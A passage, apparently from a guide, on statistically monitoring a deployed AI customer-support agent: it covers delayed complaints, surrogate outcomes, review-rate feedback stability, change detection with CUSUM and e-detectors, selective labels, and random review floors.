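The correction also assumes that complaints about harm arrive as fast as other complaints. Suppose customers annoyed by a slow reply complain within a week, while those given a wrong refund complain in the sixth week. Normally, about 100 of the 114 complaints arrive in the first week, so the company sets H(1) at 87%. After the error rate triples, 99 complaints arrive in the first week. The company corrects this to 113, but the true figure is 142. The estimate doesn't rise because none of the complaints about wrong refunds has arrived yet.

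Separate delay curves for different types of complaint would help. For wrong refunds, the curve would stay at zero for five weeks, so the company would at least know that it had no information about them yet.

A new version of the agent can also change how long complaints take to arrive. Suppose it tells customers to allow two more weeks for a refund to appear, and they all complain two weeks later than before. If a week's cases will eventually produce 142 complaints, only 14 will have arrived after three weeks, instead of 78. The old delay curve would then give an estimated total of 26. Even if the advice is sensible, the company would see estimated complaints drop by more than three quarters and might cut review. It should therefore recheck the delay curve after each new version, and use only fully observed cases until it has done so.

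Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, work out when late results remain statistically valid. They monitor a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers, and count a miss when the set omits the right one. Their alarm is meant to go off when misses exceed a certified upper bound. For results that arrive late, they prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a preset budget under these conditions:

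- The service keeps one fixed configuration, with one certified bound b on its miss rate.
- Given the calibration data behind the bound, the misses are independent of each other and, if the certificate is correct, each has a probability of at most b.
- Given the same data, the whole schedule of delays is independent of the whole sequence of misses.
- The operator processes results in the order they arrive and decides how much weight to give each batch before seeing it.

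Delay then makes detection slower without causing more false alarms. In simulations with seven patterns of delay unrelated to the outcome, the false-alarm rate was between 1.9% and 2.2%, against a budget of 5%. The proof fails if lateness depends on whether the answer was a miss, a case Dubey and Huo explicitly exclude.

A company that counts complaints as they come in breaks the condition on delays, because bad results arrive earlier than good ones. A complaint can arrive after three weeks, but the company can't confirm that there was none until the window closes. It can fix this by recording every case's result at six weeks, complaint or not, so that all cases have the same delay, but it then loses the early information in the table above.

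The other conditions are harder to meet. Errors have to be independent, but a mistake in the refund policy can cause hundreds of them at once. The configuration also has to stay fixed, but an oversight rule is meant to change the review rate in response to evidence. The guarantee would therefore cover only periods when the company changed neither the agent nor the review rate, and even then it would apply to complaints, not harm.

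Companies can avoid some of the timing problem by contacting a sample of customers when their cases reach a fixed age. Staff will be tempted to drop customers who are slow to answer, but that would lose the late reports. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, study how to follow up predictions when an organisation can track only a limited number at once. If the organisation knows only the maximum delay, the best design under the paper's error bound is to choose predictions at random and track each one until that delay has passed. The results then get extra weight to make up for the predictions that nobody tracked.

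### Using early signals to predict late ones

A company may prefer to act on something it can observe within days. Medical researchers do this when they measure tumour size in a cancer trial instead of waiting to see how long patients survive. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several such early measures, called surrogates, into one prediction of the late outcome. The method uses one set of data to learn how the early measures predict the outcome, and a second set, usually from an experiment, to see how a change affects the early measures. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the predicted outcome between the groups with and without the change.

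The method needs three assumptions. First, who gets the treatment must be as good as random once the analysis accounts for recorded characteristics. Second, among people with the same early results, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome. Third, early results must predict the outcome in the same way in both data sets. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two data sets, because nobody in them has both a known treatment and a known outcome.

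Researchers tested the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of employment records. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters, using the relation between early and late results at three other sites. The prediction came close to the true effect on employment. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate, because the prediction leaves out chance events in later years. This is a good result, but it covers only one kind of programme and depended on the other sites being similar enough to Riverside.

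Athey and colleagues give clickbait as an example of how the index can fail. People who click on informative ads are more likely to buy, so clicks seem to be a good early measure of sales. A clickbait ad raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so the index predicts sales that never come. Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time people spend on the website to the index, which would reduce the error but might not remove it.

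In the support company, the treatment would be a new version of the agent, the early measure might be a second contact within a week, and the late outcome would be complaints. Suppose 6% of customers get in touch again, and 10% of them later complain, compared with about 0.57% of the rest, for a total of 114 complaints per 10,000 cases. The new version is better at reassuring people, so repeat contacts fall to 4%, and the index predicts 95 complaints. But reassurance doesn't correct any refunds, so if the new version has also tripled the error rate, the company may receive 142.

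The company can repeat the Riverside test on its own past updates by predicting complaints from the early signals and comparing the predictions with the complaints that arrived six weeks later. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of such comparisons. The library should include some updates that made the agent worse, since an index tested only on harmless updates may just be predicting no change.

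Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, takes a more cautious approach and measures how far the evidence has decayed while outcomes are pending. The proposed score is based on how complete, fresh, reliable and representative the evidence is. Seven kinds of proxy, including shifts in the input data, model uncertainty and disagreement between models, are meant to show when the evidence is getting worse. Solozobov tested three of them on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial changes and withholding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days.

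The combined proxies detected every change in the mix of transactions but never detected a change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. No method that uses only the inputs can detect that kind of change. At day 60 the evidence score was 0.242 under such a change and 0.418 with no change, but Solozobov knew which change was present because it was part of the experiment. The study also does not establish what a company should do at a given score.

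Something similar can happen in support work if the company changes its refund policy and the agent keeps applying the old one. Customers ask the same questions as before and the agent answers with the same confidence, but the answers are now wrong. A monitor that tracks only the questions can't detect the problem.

### How delay makes the review rate swing

Delay causes trouble even if the complaint figures are accurate. Suppose an oversight rule closes a fraction k of the gap each week between the current review rate and the rate warranted by the agent's performance. Complaints arrive T weeks late, so the rule responds to the gap as it was T weeks ago. If x(t) is the gap at time t, then dx/dt = −k × x(t − T).

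On the boundary between swings that die out and swings that grow, the gap follows a steady wave, x(t) = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives cos(ωT) = 0 and ω = k × sin(ωT). The smallest solution has ωT = π/2 and ω = k, so the rule is stable only if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a six-week lag, k must be below about 0.26. At that limit, a full swing takes four times the lag, or 24 weeks. To avoid overshooting altogether, kT must be at most 1/e, which with the same lag means closing no more than about 6% of the gap per week. These limits are slightly lower if the company adjusts the rate weekly instead of continuously.

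The table follows a company that is reviewing 30% of cases when its agent gets worse and the share that needs review jumps to 50%. The company adjusts its review rate every week, but outcomes take six weeks to arrive.

| Weeks after the change | Review rate, k = 0.05 | Review rate, k = 0.1 | Review rate, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 34% | 38% | 54% |
| 16 | 40% | 49% | 79% |
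| 22 | 44% | 53% | 47% |
| 28 | 46% | 52% | 11% |

At k = 0.3, the company passes the right review rate in week 10 but keeps adding review, because the complaints still coming in are about cases from before the first increase. Later it cuts review too far, again because complaints arrive late. The agent has not changed since week 0 and the right rate is still 50%, but by week 28 the company reviews 11% of cases, and 137 errors a week reach users instead of 90.

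A rule can swing like this and still be right on average. Wang and Simeone also study a rule that corrects itself using delayed results, and prove that its average loss approaches the target for any data and any delays up to a maximum d. One term in their bound on the remaining error is (d + 1)/T, where T is now the number of rounds. If each case is a round, d is 60,000 and a year has 520,000 rounds, so this term allows an error of about 12 percentage points after a year, when the complaint rate itself is only around 1%. The term would take 115 years to shrink to 0.1 points. This is a worst case, and actual errors would normally be much smaller. The proof also requires that the most cautious setting eliminates the loss, but full review in the example still misses a fifth of errors.

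The company could prevent most of the swinging by setting the review rate according to an estimate of the agent's own error rate. It would get this estimate by correcting the complaints for the review rate six weeks ago. In the table, the estimate would stay at the new error rate however much review the company added, so the review rate would move to 50% and stay there. The estimate would still be six weeks old. It also depends on the catch rate, so if overloaded reviewers missed more errors, the company could still conclude that the agent had got worse and add even more review.

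### Limiting harm while results are outstanding

The company should lower review more slowly than it raises it, because too much review wastes staff time, while too little harms customers. It also needs to wait after each cut. If it cuts review from 40% to 20%, 10% and then 5% in successive weeks, it will reach 5% four weeks before the first complaint arrives about a case handled at 20%. The company can raise review without waiting for complaints if reviewers start finding more errors.

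Waiting doesn't protect customers if the agent gets worse after the last cut in review, so the company also has to limit what the agent can do in six weeks. Errors that staff can undo are much less serious, because the company can correct them once the complaints arrive. Suppose a tenth of the agent's cases involve a permanent action, such as deleting an account, and errors are as common in those cases as in the rest. Of the 864 errors in the bad six weeks, about 86 would be permanent. Reviewing every case that involves a permanent action in advance would cut that to 18, but would take 950 more reviews a week. For some actions, a delay would take less work. For example, the company could disable an account for six weeks before deleting it, so that a customer who complains in time can get it back.

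When the company itself changes the agent, it can give the new version only a tenth of the cases at first. If the new version has three times the error rate, it causes about 58 additional errors in six weeks instead of 576. But the company also gets only a tenth of the evidence. The new version would produce about 14 complaints a week, compared with 11 from the old version on the same cases, and that difference is smaller than the normal variation from week to week. The company therefore has to run the trial for longer or read more of its cases.

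## Detecting that the agent has become worse

The number of harmful errors reviewers find varies from week to week even when the agent hasn't changed. At a 5% review rate, reviewers at the support company read 500 cases a week, and on average 2.5 of them contain a harmful error. A week with five or more errors could mean the agent has got worse, but it also happens by chance about one week in nine.

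Statisticians call this problem *sequential change detection*. Results arrive one at a time, their distribution may change at an unknown moment, and after each result the company either raises an alarm or keeps waiting. The *false-alarm interval* is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time from a real deterioration to the alarm. A more sensitive alarm shortens both, so the company must choose how many false alarms it will tolerate. In the example, it accepts about one every 200 weeks, or nearly four years.

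### Why a weekly significance test fails

If an agent has not become worse, an ordinary test run every week at the 5% level will still give a false alarm in 5% of weeks. That is ten false alarms on average over 200 weeks, with a 93% chance of at least one in the first year. Managers who repeatedly investigate alarms and find nothing will soon stop investigating.

Testing all the data since launch every week gives the test repeated chances to be wrong, and if this continues long enough, a false alarm is practically certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this with simulated yes-or-no outcomes in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They computed a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. It met that standard when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they kept checking as the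 data came in, the share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restores the guarantee, but it makes the test less likely to detect a real decline because it ignores how much the data overlap from one check to the next.

The company could instead test each week separately with a stricter limit. Eight or more errors among 500 reviewed cases would occur by chance about once in 240 weeks. If the agent's error rate tripled to 1.5%, this limit would catch the change in about two weeks on average, which may be enough for a company concerned only about sudden, large failures. But the limit ignores earlier weeks, so three consecutive weeks with seven errors each would not trigger it. If the error rate only doubled, to 1%, the limit would take seven or eight weeks on average to catch the change, while a method that combines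 evidence across weeks can catch it in about four.

### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page published such a method, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM, in 1954. The company specifies the ordinary error rate, 0.5%, and a worse rate that it wants to catch, 1.5%. It then keeps a running sum:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. After each reviewed case, divide the probability of its result at the worse rate by the probability at the ordinary rate, and take the natural logarithm.
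3. Add this number to the sum. If the sum is now below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

A case with a harmful error adds ln(1.5/0.5) = 1.099 to the sum. A correct case adds ln(98.5/99.5) = −0.0101, so it takes 109 correct cases to cancel one error. At the ordinary error rate of 0.5%, reviewers find an error about every 200 cases, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 1.5%, they find one about every 67 cases, so the sum rises.

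Resetting the sum at zero keeps earlier good performance from delaying the detection of a decline. Without the reset, a year of ordinary performance at 500 reviews a week would bring the sum to about −119. If the error rate then tripled, the sum would take 36 weeks to get back to zero.

The threshold controls false alarms. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) gives the standard result that a threshold of ln γ makes the false-alarm interval at least γ cases. At 500 reviews a week, an interval of 200 weeks is 100,000 cases, so the threshold is ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5. The sum needs at least 11 errors in fairly quick succession to reach it.

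### How fast a detector can be

The delay depends partly on the sum at the moment the agent deteriorates. If chance errors have already raised it to 4, the alarm comes sooner than if it is at zero. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed detection rules that are optimal when false alarms are very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes the criterion behind them. The criterion applies only to detectors with a false-alarm interval of at least γ, and ranks them by their worst-case expected delay across every moment when the change could occur and every sequence of results that could precede it.

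Lorden proved that the CUSUM is close to optimal by this criterion. Later researchers proved that it is exactly optimal if the company knows both error rates, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, report. When false alarms are rare, its delay in cases is approximately

delay = ln γ / I, where I = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Here p₀ and p₁ are the error rates before and after the change, and I is the average amount that each case adds to the sum after the change. Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the detector has to collect ln γ nats of evidence and gets I nats, on average, from each observation. That paper tries to detect where a language model's answer starts to contain invented content. The signals it uses carry about 3.5 nats per token (a word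 or part of a word), so an ideal detector could react within a token or two.

A reviewed support case carries far less:

I = 0.015 × 1.0986 − 0.985 × 0.0101 = 0.00653 nats.

Most reviewed cases are correct at either error rate, so most provide little evidence of which rate applies. At a 5% review rate, detecting the change takes 11.51/0.00653 = 1,763 reviewed cases, or 3.5 weeks.

The company can monitor complaints on all 10,000 cases a week. With 5% review, the share of cases that lead to a complaint rises from 1.139% to 1.418% when the agent's error rate triples. Each case therefore provides only 0.000319 nats of information. A false-alarm interval of 200 weeks is now 2,000,000 cases, and the natural logarithm of that number is 14.51. The detection delay is 14.51/0.000319, or about 45,400 cases. That many cases take 4.5 weeks to accumulate, and the complaint data arrives six weeks late.

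| Review rate | Reviews per week | Delay using reviews | Weeks of complaint data needed | Delay using complaints, with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 8.1 weeks | 4.3 | 10.3 weeks |
| 5% | 500 | 3.5 weeks | 4.5 | 10.5 weeks |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.9 weeks | 4.9 | 10.9 weeks |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1.0 weeks | 5.8 | 11.8 weeks |

Complaints become slightly less useful as review increases, because reviewers remove some of the errors that customers would have complained about.

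At a 5% review rate, reviews and complaints provide almost the same amount of evidence per week. A reviewed case is about 20 times as informative as a case where the company knows only whether the customer complained, but there are 20 times as many cases of the second kind. Most of the difference in delay therefore comes from the lag in complaints. After the deterioration, 144 errors reach users each week, so about 510 get through before reviews trigger an alarm and about 1,520 before complaints do. By this formula, random review is faster than complaints if reviewers read at least about 150 cases a week. A signal as informative as complaints but only a week late would be faster than reviewing 2% of cases, but not faster than reviewing 5%.

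The table applies if reviewers find every error, or if their findings are fully corrected for the errors they miss. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and nobody looks for the rest, the error rate they report rises from 0.4% to 1.2% when the agent gets worse, and detecting the change at 5% review takes 4.4 weeks instead of 3.5. Dividing the reported rate by 0.8 would give the right error rate but would not recover the evidence lost with the missed errors.

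The formula is also only approximate. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial, warns that a similar formula for a related detector can be a poor estimate unless false alarms are very rare. In this example, the formula sets the threshold too high. Only an error can raise the sum, and only one case in 200 contains an error, so a threshold of 11.5 would cause false alarms far less often than once in 200 weeks. A closer calculation gives a threshold of about 5.8 for a 5% review rate. The delay is then about 1.6 weeks for reviews, and 1.7 weeks plus the lag for complaints. The simple limit of eight errors, with its two-week delay, seemed to beat the CUSUM because the CUSUM's threshold was too high. In practice, the company can find the threshold by simulating the chart many times at the ordinary error rate.

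Lengthening the interval between false alarms delays detection only slightly. By the formula, going from 200 weeks to 2,000 adds 353 reviewed cases to the delay, or 0.7 weeks at 5% review. The size of the deterioration affects the delay much more. If the error rate only doubles, each reviewed case carries 0.0019 nats of information, and the formula gives a delay of nearly 12 weeks.

### When nobody knows how bad the agent will get

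A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the error rate to 1.5% can barely detect small increases. At any error rate below about 0.91%, correct cases lower the sum faster than errors raise it. A rise from 0.5% to 0.9% could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, although the agent would harm almost twice as many customers.

Newer methods don't require choosing a single worse rate in advance. They use *e-processes*, which are easiest to understand as bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's error rate is at most 0.5%. Before each reviewed case, the gambler chooses a stake λ, and the result multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(X − 0.005), where X is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the claim is true, no choice of stakes makes money on average. Formally, an e-process is a quantity that is never negative and, if the claim is true, has an expected value of at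 most 1 whenever the gambler stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. Once the gambler has $20, the company can reject the claim at the 5% level, however many times it has looked.

With a stake of 2.01, an error triples the gambler's money and a correct case reduces it by about 1%. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios that the CUSUM uses, so the betting method generalises the CUSUM.

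*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to individual agent runs. After each step of a task, another model scores the agent's work, and the method turns the scores into a test of whether the run will succeed. The test limits the chance of stopping a good run. On one dataset, stopping bad runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. A support company could use this method to send doubtful cases to a reviewer. Detecting a decline in the agent's overall performance is a different problem, because the decline can begin at any case.

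A single gambler who started at launch would be no use for that. After 100 weeks of ordinary performance, almost all of the original dollar would be gone. Shin and colleagues therefore start a new gambler with $1 at every case and add up everyone's money, which gives what they call an *e-detector*. If L is the factor by which the latest result multiplies each bet, the total M follows a simple rule:

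new M = L × (old M + 1).

The alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α. While the agent is unchanged, the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of cases by then. The total at the alarm is at least 1/α, so on average at least 1/α cases pass before a false alarm. For the support company at 5% review, the alarm would sound when the total reaches $100,000.

Because the error rate is unknown, each gambler can split the dollar between several stakes, such as those suited to error rates of 0.75%, 1%, 1.5%, 3% and 6%. Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors is still an e-detector, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. With five equal parts, the best stake starts with 20 cents and has to grow five times as much as a full dollar would. After a rise to 1.5%, the extra growth takes at most about 250 more reviewed cases, or half a week at 5% review.

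The guarantee also needs weaker assumptions than the CUSUM formula. It holds as long as each reviewed case has at most a 0.5% chance of containing a harmful error, given everything seen before it. Cases don't have to be independent or have the same error rate.

Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's games from 2010 to 2018. They set the detector to look for a rise in the team's average points difference from −1 or lower to above +1, with an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms. They assumed nothing about the distribution of scores except that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

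A company may not want an alarm for every statistically clear change. Podkopaev and Ramdas distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, where the data changes but the model performs about as well as before. Their method computes an upper bound on the model's original error rate and a lower bound on its current rate. It raises an alarm only if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The lower bound remains valid however often the company checks it, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit. The method also works when the correct answers arrive late and in batches.

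They tested it on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits away from their usual position was consistently harmful, although this arguably disturbs a human reader least. In a test with photographs, light fog was harmless and only the heaviest fog consistently triggered a warning. People are evidently poor at guessing which changes in the input will hurt a model, so a support company that increased review every time customers asked about something new would waste much of the added review.

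One version of this method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent problem. After 100 weeks at 0.5% and ten at 1.5%, the average is only 0.59%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the remedy of starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method that is expected to detect larger rises in the model's average loss sooner.

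### Letting the evidence decide how often to look

So far the review rate has been fixed while the company watches for a change. Banerjee and Veeravalli's method, DE-CuSum, also uses the running sum to determine when to review cases. The sum may go below zero. While it is negative, the monitor skips cases, and each skipped case raises the sum by a small fixed amount μ until it is back at zero. Before any change, each reviewed case lowers the sum by an average of I₀, so the share of cases reviewed is roughly μ/(μ + I₀).

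For the support agent, I₀ is 0.00456. To review 5% of cases on average, the company would set μ at 0.00024. A reviewer reads one case and, if it is correct, skips the next 43. If it contains an error, the sum jumps to 1.099 and the reviewer reads every case until the sum falls below zero again, which takes at least 109 correct cases. In an ordinary week, the company would do about 220 routine reviews and find roughly one error, which would trigger about 240 more reviews.

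This design would take about two-thirds of a week to raise an alarm after the error rate triples, with most of that time spent finding the first error or two. Steady random review at the same average rate, with the threshold set in the same cautious way, would take 3.5 weeks. The drawback is that reviewers must be able to switch at any moment from checking one case in 44 to checking every case, and keep that up for a day or more. A company whose reviewers work fixed shifts can't get the full benefit.

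In simulations, Banerjee and Veeravalli compared DE-CuSum with a plain CUSUM that used a coin toss to decide whether to take each observation. When both methods took 50% of the observations, DE-CuSum detected the change considerably faster than the coin-toss version and only slightly slower than a CUSUM that took every observation. At 25%, DE-CuSum took about six observation periods longer than the CUSUM that took every observation. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) extends the method to changes of unknown size.

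These methods use earlier reviews to decide when to check again. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies whether readily available signals can help with that decision. In this design, a monitor sees every input to a model but must use part of a limited budget to find out whether an answer was right. A change in the inputs triggers intensive checking, but only the checked answers can raise an alarm.

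A change in inputs shouldn't raise an alarm by itself. In Cao's data, a model trained to predict income from California census records was wrong 17.1% of the time in California. Records from South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate rose to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in Washington.

The main theorem applies to rules that choose which cases to check using only the results of earlier checks. If such a rule suitably controls false alarms and checks a share b of cases in normal times, its worst-case detection delay is at least about (ln A)/h + 1/b, where A sets how rare false alarms must be and h is the information in each checked case. The first term is the time needed to collect evidence even if every case is checked. The second is the wait for the next check, since a problem can start just after the last one. Signals that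 are easy to collect can remove this wait, but only when the harmful change also alters the inputs.

In simulations, the delay in detecting a decline stayed near 1,300 cases as the checking budget shrank when the method used easily collected signals. With the fastest of 12 rules that used only past checks, the delay rose from 4,692 to 20,601 cases. On census data, the best of three such rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the method that used the easily collected signals.

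The method performed badly in two situations. When Cao made the model's errors more common without changing the inputs, the version that relied only on easily collected signals failed to detect the change in all 500 runs at the smallest budget, even after 200,000 cases. A hybrid that also did some checking regardless of the inputs missed it in 49 runs. When the inputs changed harmlessly, as in Washington, the method requested checks on more than 99% of cases.

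At 5% review, the support company's unavoidable wait of 1/b is only 20 cases, or about 20 minutes' work for the agent. Collecting the evidence takes around 2,200 cases even if reviewers read every case. Cheap signals would save proportionally more for an organisation that can check only one case in a thousand.

The design still suggests a use for user metrics. If repeat contacts or bad ratings rise, the company could review more cases for a while, but base the alarm only on what the reviewers find. The extra cases have to be a random sample of those that follow, unless the company weights the results to correct for how the cases were chosen. Reviewers who picked out suspicious cases would find more errors even if the agent had not changed.

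Cao also shows that an average false-alarm interval can be misleading. A detector that raises a false alarm immediately in 95% of launches can still meet the required average if it waits more than 20 times that long in the other 5%. An ordinary CUSUM doesn't behave like this, but even with an average interval of 200 weeks, it has about a 23% chance of a false alarm in the first year. The company should therefore also limit the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period.

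### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means that the results no longer fit the old error rate, but it doesn't identify the cause. People could attribute the change in the Cavaliers' points difference to LeBron James only because they followed the team.

Suppose 10% of the support agent's cases are complicated refunds, with an error rate of 3.2%, and the other 90% have an error rate of 0.2%. The overall rate is 0.5%. If a product recall raises the share of complicated refunds to 43%, the overall rate rises to 1.5%, although the agent handles each type of case as well as before. More review is still justified because more customers are harmed. Giving complicated refunds to staff would help, but going back to the previous version of the agent would not.

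Reviewers can also set off an alarm by becoming stricter, perhaps after new training. A price rise that annoys everyone can set off an alarm based on complaints. If the complaint rate among customers unaffected by the agent's errors rises from 1% to about 1.3%, complaints increase by as much as they would if the agent's errors tripled.

| What changed | Errors found in random review | Complaints six weeks later | How to check |
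|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes more mistakes | Rise | Rise | Run the old and new versions on the same stored cases |
| Customers bring harder cases | Rise | Rise | Compare error rates within each type of case |
| Reviewers become stricter | Rise | No rise | Have them read old cases again without saying so |
| Reviewers miss more errors | Fall | Hardly change at a low review rate | Have a second person read cases they approved |
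| Customers complain more readily | No change | Rise | See whether complaints also rise about cases without errors |

A drop in the share of errors that reviewers catch can also hide a rise in the agent's error rate. If the agent's error rate triples while overworked reviewers go from catching 80% of errors to catching 27%, they report errors in 0.4% of cases both before and after, so charts based on their findings would show no change.

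The last time the CUSUM was at zero is a reasonable estimate of when the deterioration began. The company can compare that date with its records of model updates, policy changes and new reviewers, and can re-examine the cases handled since then. It should use a fresh random sample, rather than those same cases, to estimate the new error rate. Those cases set off the alarm because they contained many errors, some of them by chance, so they will tend to make the agent look worse than it is.

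## Measuring errors directly by random human review

Most of the detection methods above assume that reviewers read a steady share of cases. An oversight rule changes that share, and each change distorts the evidence from reviews and from users.

Reviewers find fewer errors when they read fewer cases. The support agent makes 50 harmful errors a week, and reviewers catch 80% of those in the cases they read. On average they find eight a week at a 20% review rate and two at 5%. If the rate dropped from 20% to 5%, a manager who watched only the count would think errors had fallen by three quarters, even though the agent hadn't changed.

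A rule based on that count can lower the review rate even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the company halves its review rate after any week in which reviewers find fewer than five errors. At a 20% review rate, this happens by chance in one week out of ten. Review then falls to 10%, where reviewers find four errors in an average week and the chance of another cut is 63%. At 5%, the chance is 95%. If the agent's error rate triples once review has reached 2.5%, reviewers still find only three errors in an average week, and the chance of another cut is 82%.

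More errors reach users as the review rate falls. With the same agent, 10 errors a week get through under full review and 48 at a 5% review rate. A company that reviewed every case in spring and 5% of cases in summer would see harm rise almost fivefold, and might wrongly blame the latest model update.

### Agent performance and system reliability

Chatrath and colleagues distinguish the agent's own performance from the reliability of the whole system, which includes the reviewers. They calculate the system's reliability as

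share not reviewed × success rate without review + share reviewed × success rate after review.

The support agent avoids harmful errors in 99.5% of cases. Reviewers correct four fifths of the harmful errors in the cases they review, so 99.9% of those cases end without one. The system's reliability is therefore 99.52% when reviewers check 5% of cases and 99.9% when they check all of them.

The company should use the system's reliability to judge how many customers it harms, and the agent's own error rate to decide how much to review. A manager who confuses the two might see ten errors a week reach users during a year of full review and conclude that the agent would cause about ten a week working alone. It would cause 50, because reviewers were catching the other 40.

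The success rate after review is often a guess. Chatrath and colleagues allow a company to assume a value if it states the assumption openly. If the company estimates the value from data, it should carry the uncertainty through the calculation or use the lower end of the plausible range. They also suggest calculating the worst reviewer performance at which the plan still meets its target. For example, if the support company reviews half its cases and wants at most 30 errors a week to reach users, its reviewers must catch at least 80% of the errors in the cases they review. Reviewers who receive only the hardest cases may catch a smaller share of errors, so the catch rate may also depend on which cases are chosen for review.

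### When people choose which cases to check

The company can correct for the amount of review by dividing the errors found by the cases reviewed. Eight errors in 2,000 cases and two in 500 both come to 0.4%. But this rate describes the agent's work as a whole only if the reviewed cases resemble the unreviewed ones.

Suppose an experienced employee picks 500 odd-looking chats a week and finds 16 errors in them. Applied to all 10,000 cases, that rate would mean 320 errors a week, far more than the agent makes. When the employee goes on holiday and a colleague picks 500 chats at random, the count falls to about two. The company might wrongly conclude that the agent has improved.

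In what statisticians call the *selective labels problem*, an organisation learns the right answer only for some cases, and its own earlier decisions determine which ones. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a decision system come from the same system that people want to improve.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses pretrial release to illustrate the problem. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if a judge releases that person. Suppose judges detain people who seem evasive in the courtroom, and the written record doesn't mention evasiveness. Among defendants with identical records, those released then pose less risk than those detained. An algorithm that learns only from released defendants will underestimate the risk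 posed by detained defendants.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the person choosing the cases knows more than the record contains. To get a single estimate, it assumes that selection is as good as random among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has a real chance of selection.

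People who choose cases by judgement often break the second condition. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that experts never check some cases because they look so clear. The support company might never read a short, friendly chat that ends in a small refund. It would then have no evidence about the cases in which customers are least likely to notice an underpayment.

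The problem grows if past findings determine where people look next. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crimes where the software sends them, those crimes enter the records, and the software sends more officers to the same place.

They model this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other. The second should get about 52% of the visits, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all of them. If the two rates are equal, the long-run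 split is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn started with.

Reports from residents reduce this effect because people can report crimes regardless of where the police are. In simulations based on drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods, the one with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the visits, but it received all of them when the software used only crimes that officers had discovered. The paper's formula gives about 60% when residents' reports have equal weight. This optimistically assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

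A support company would create the same loop if it assigned next week's reviews to the types of case where reviewers found errors this week. Complaints would help, as residents' reports do, but they arrive six weeks late and come from under a third of harmed customers. Concentrating review on the worst type of case may still be sensible because it stops more errors, but the company might stop reading the other types and be unable to tell when one of them gets worse.

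### The random review floor

The remedy is a *random review floor*, a minimum share of cases that the company selects at random and reviews regardless of other signals. It satisfies both conditions for a single estimate because selection is random and every case can be selected.

Software should draw the random sample, and reviewers should not be able to swap a tedious case for an easier one. The company also has to record each case's probability of being selected. It can then use *inverse-probability weighting* (the Horvitz–Thompson estimator), which counts each error found as 1 divided by the probability of reviewing that case.

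If reviewers check 5% of the agent's work and find two errors, the company multiplies by 20 and estimates that they would have found 40 by reading everything with the same care. Reviewers miss a fifth of errors, so the company divides 40 by 0.8 and estimates that the agent made 50. Finding eight errors at a 20% review rate gives the same estimate.

Ensign and colleagues repair the policing software in a similar way. If officers visit an area 90% of the time, the repaired system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there before updating its predictions. In simulations, the split of police visits between areas then settled around the true ratio of crime between them. They apply the correction only to crimes officers discover, because residents' reports don't depend on where the police go.

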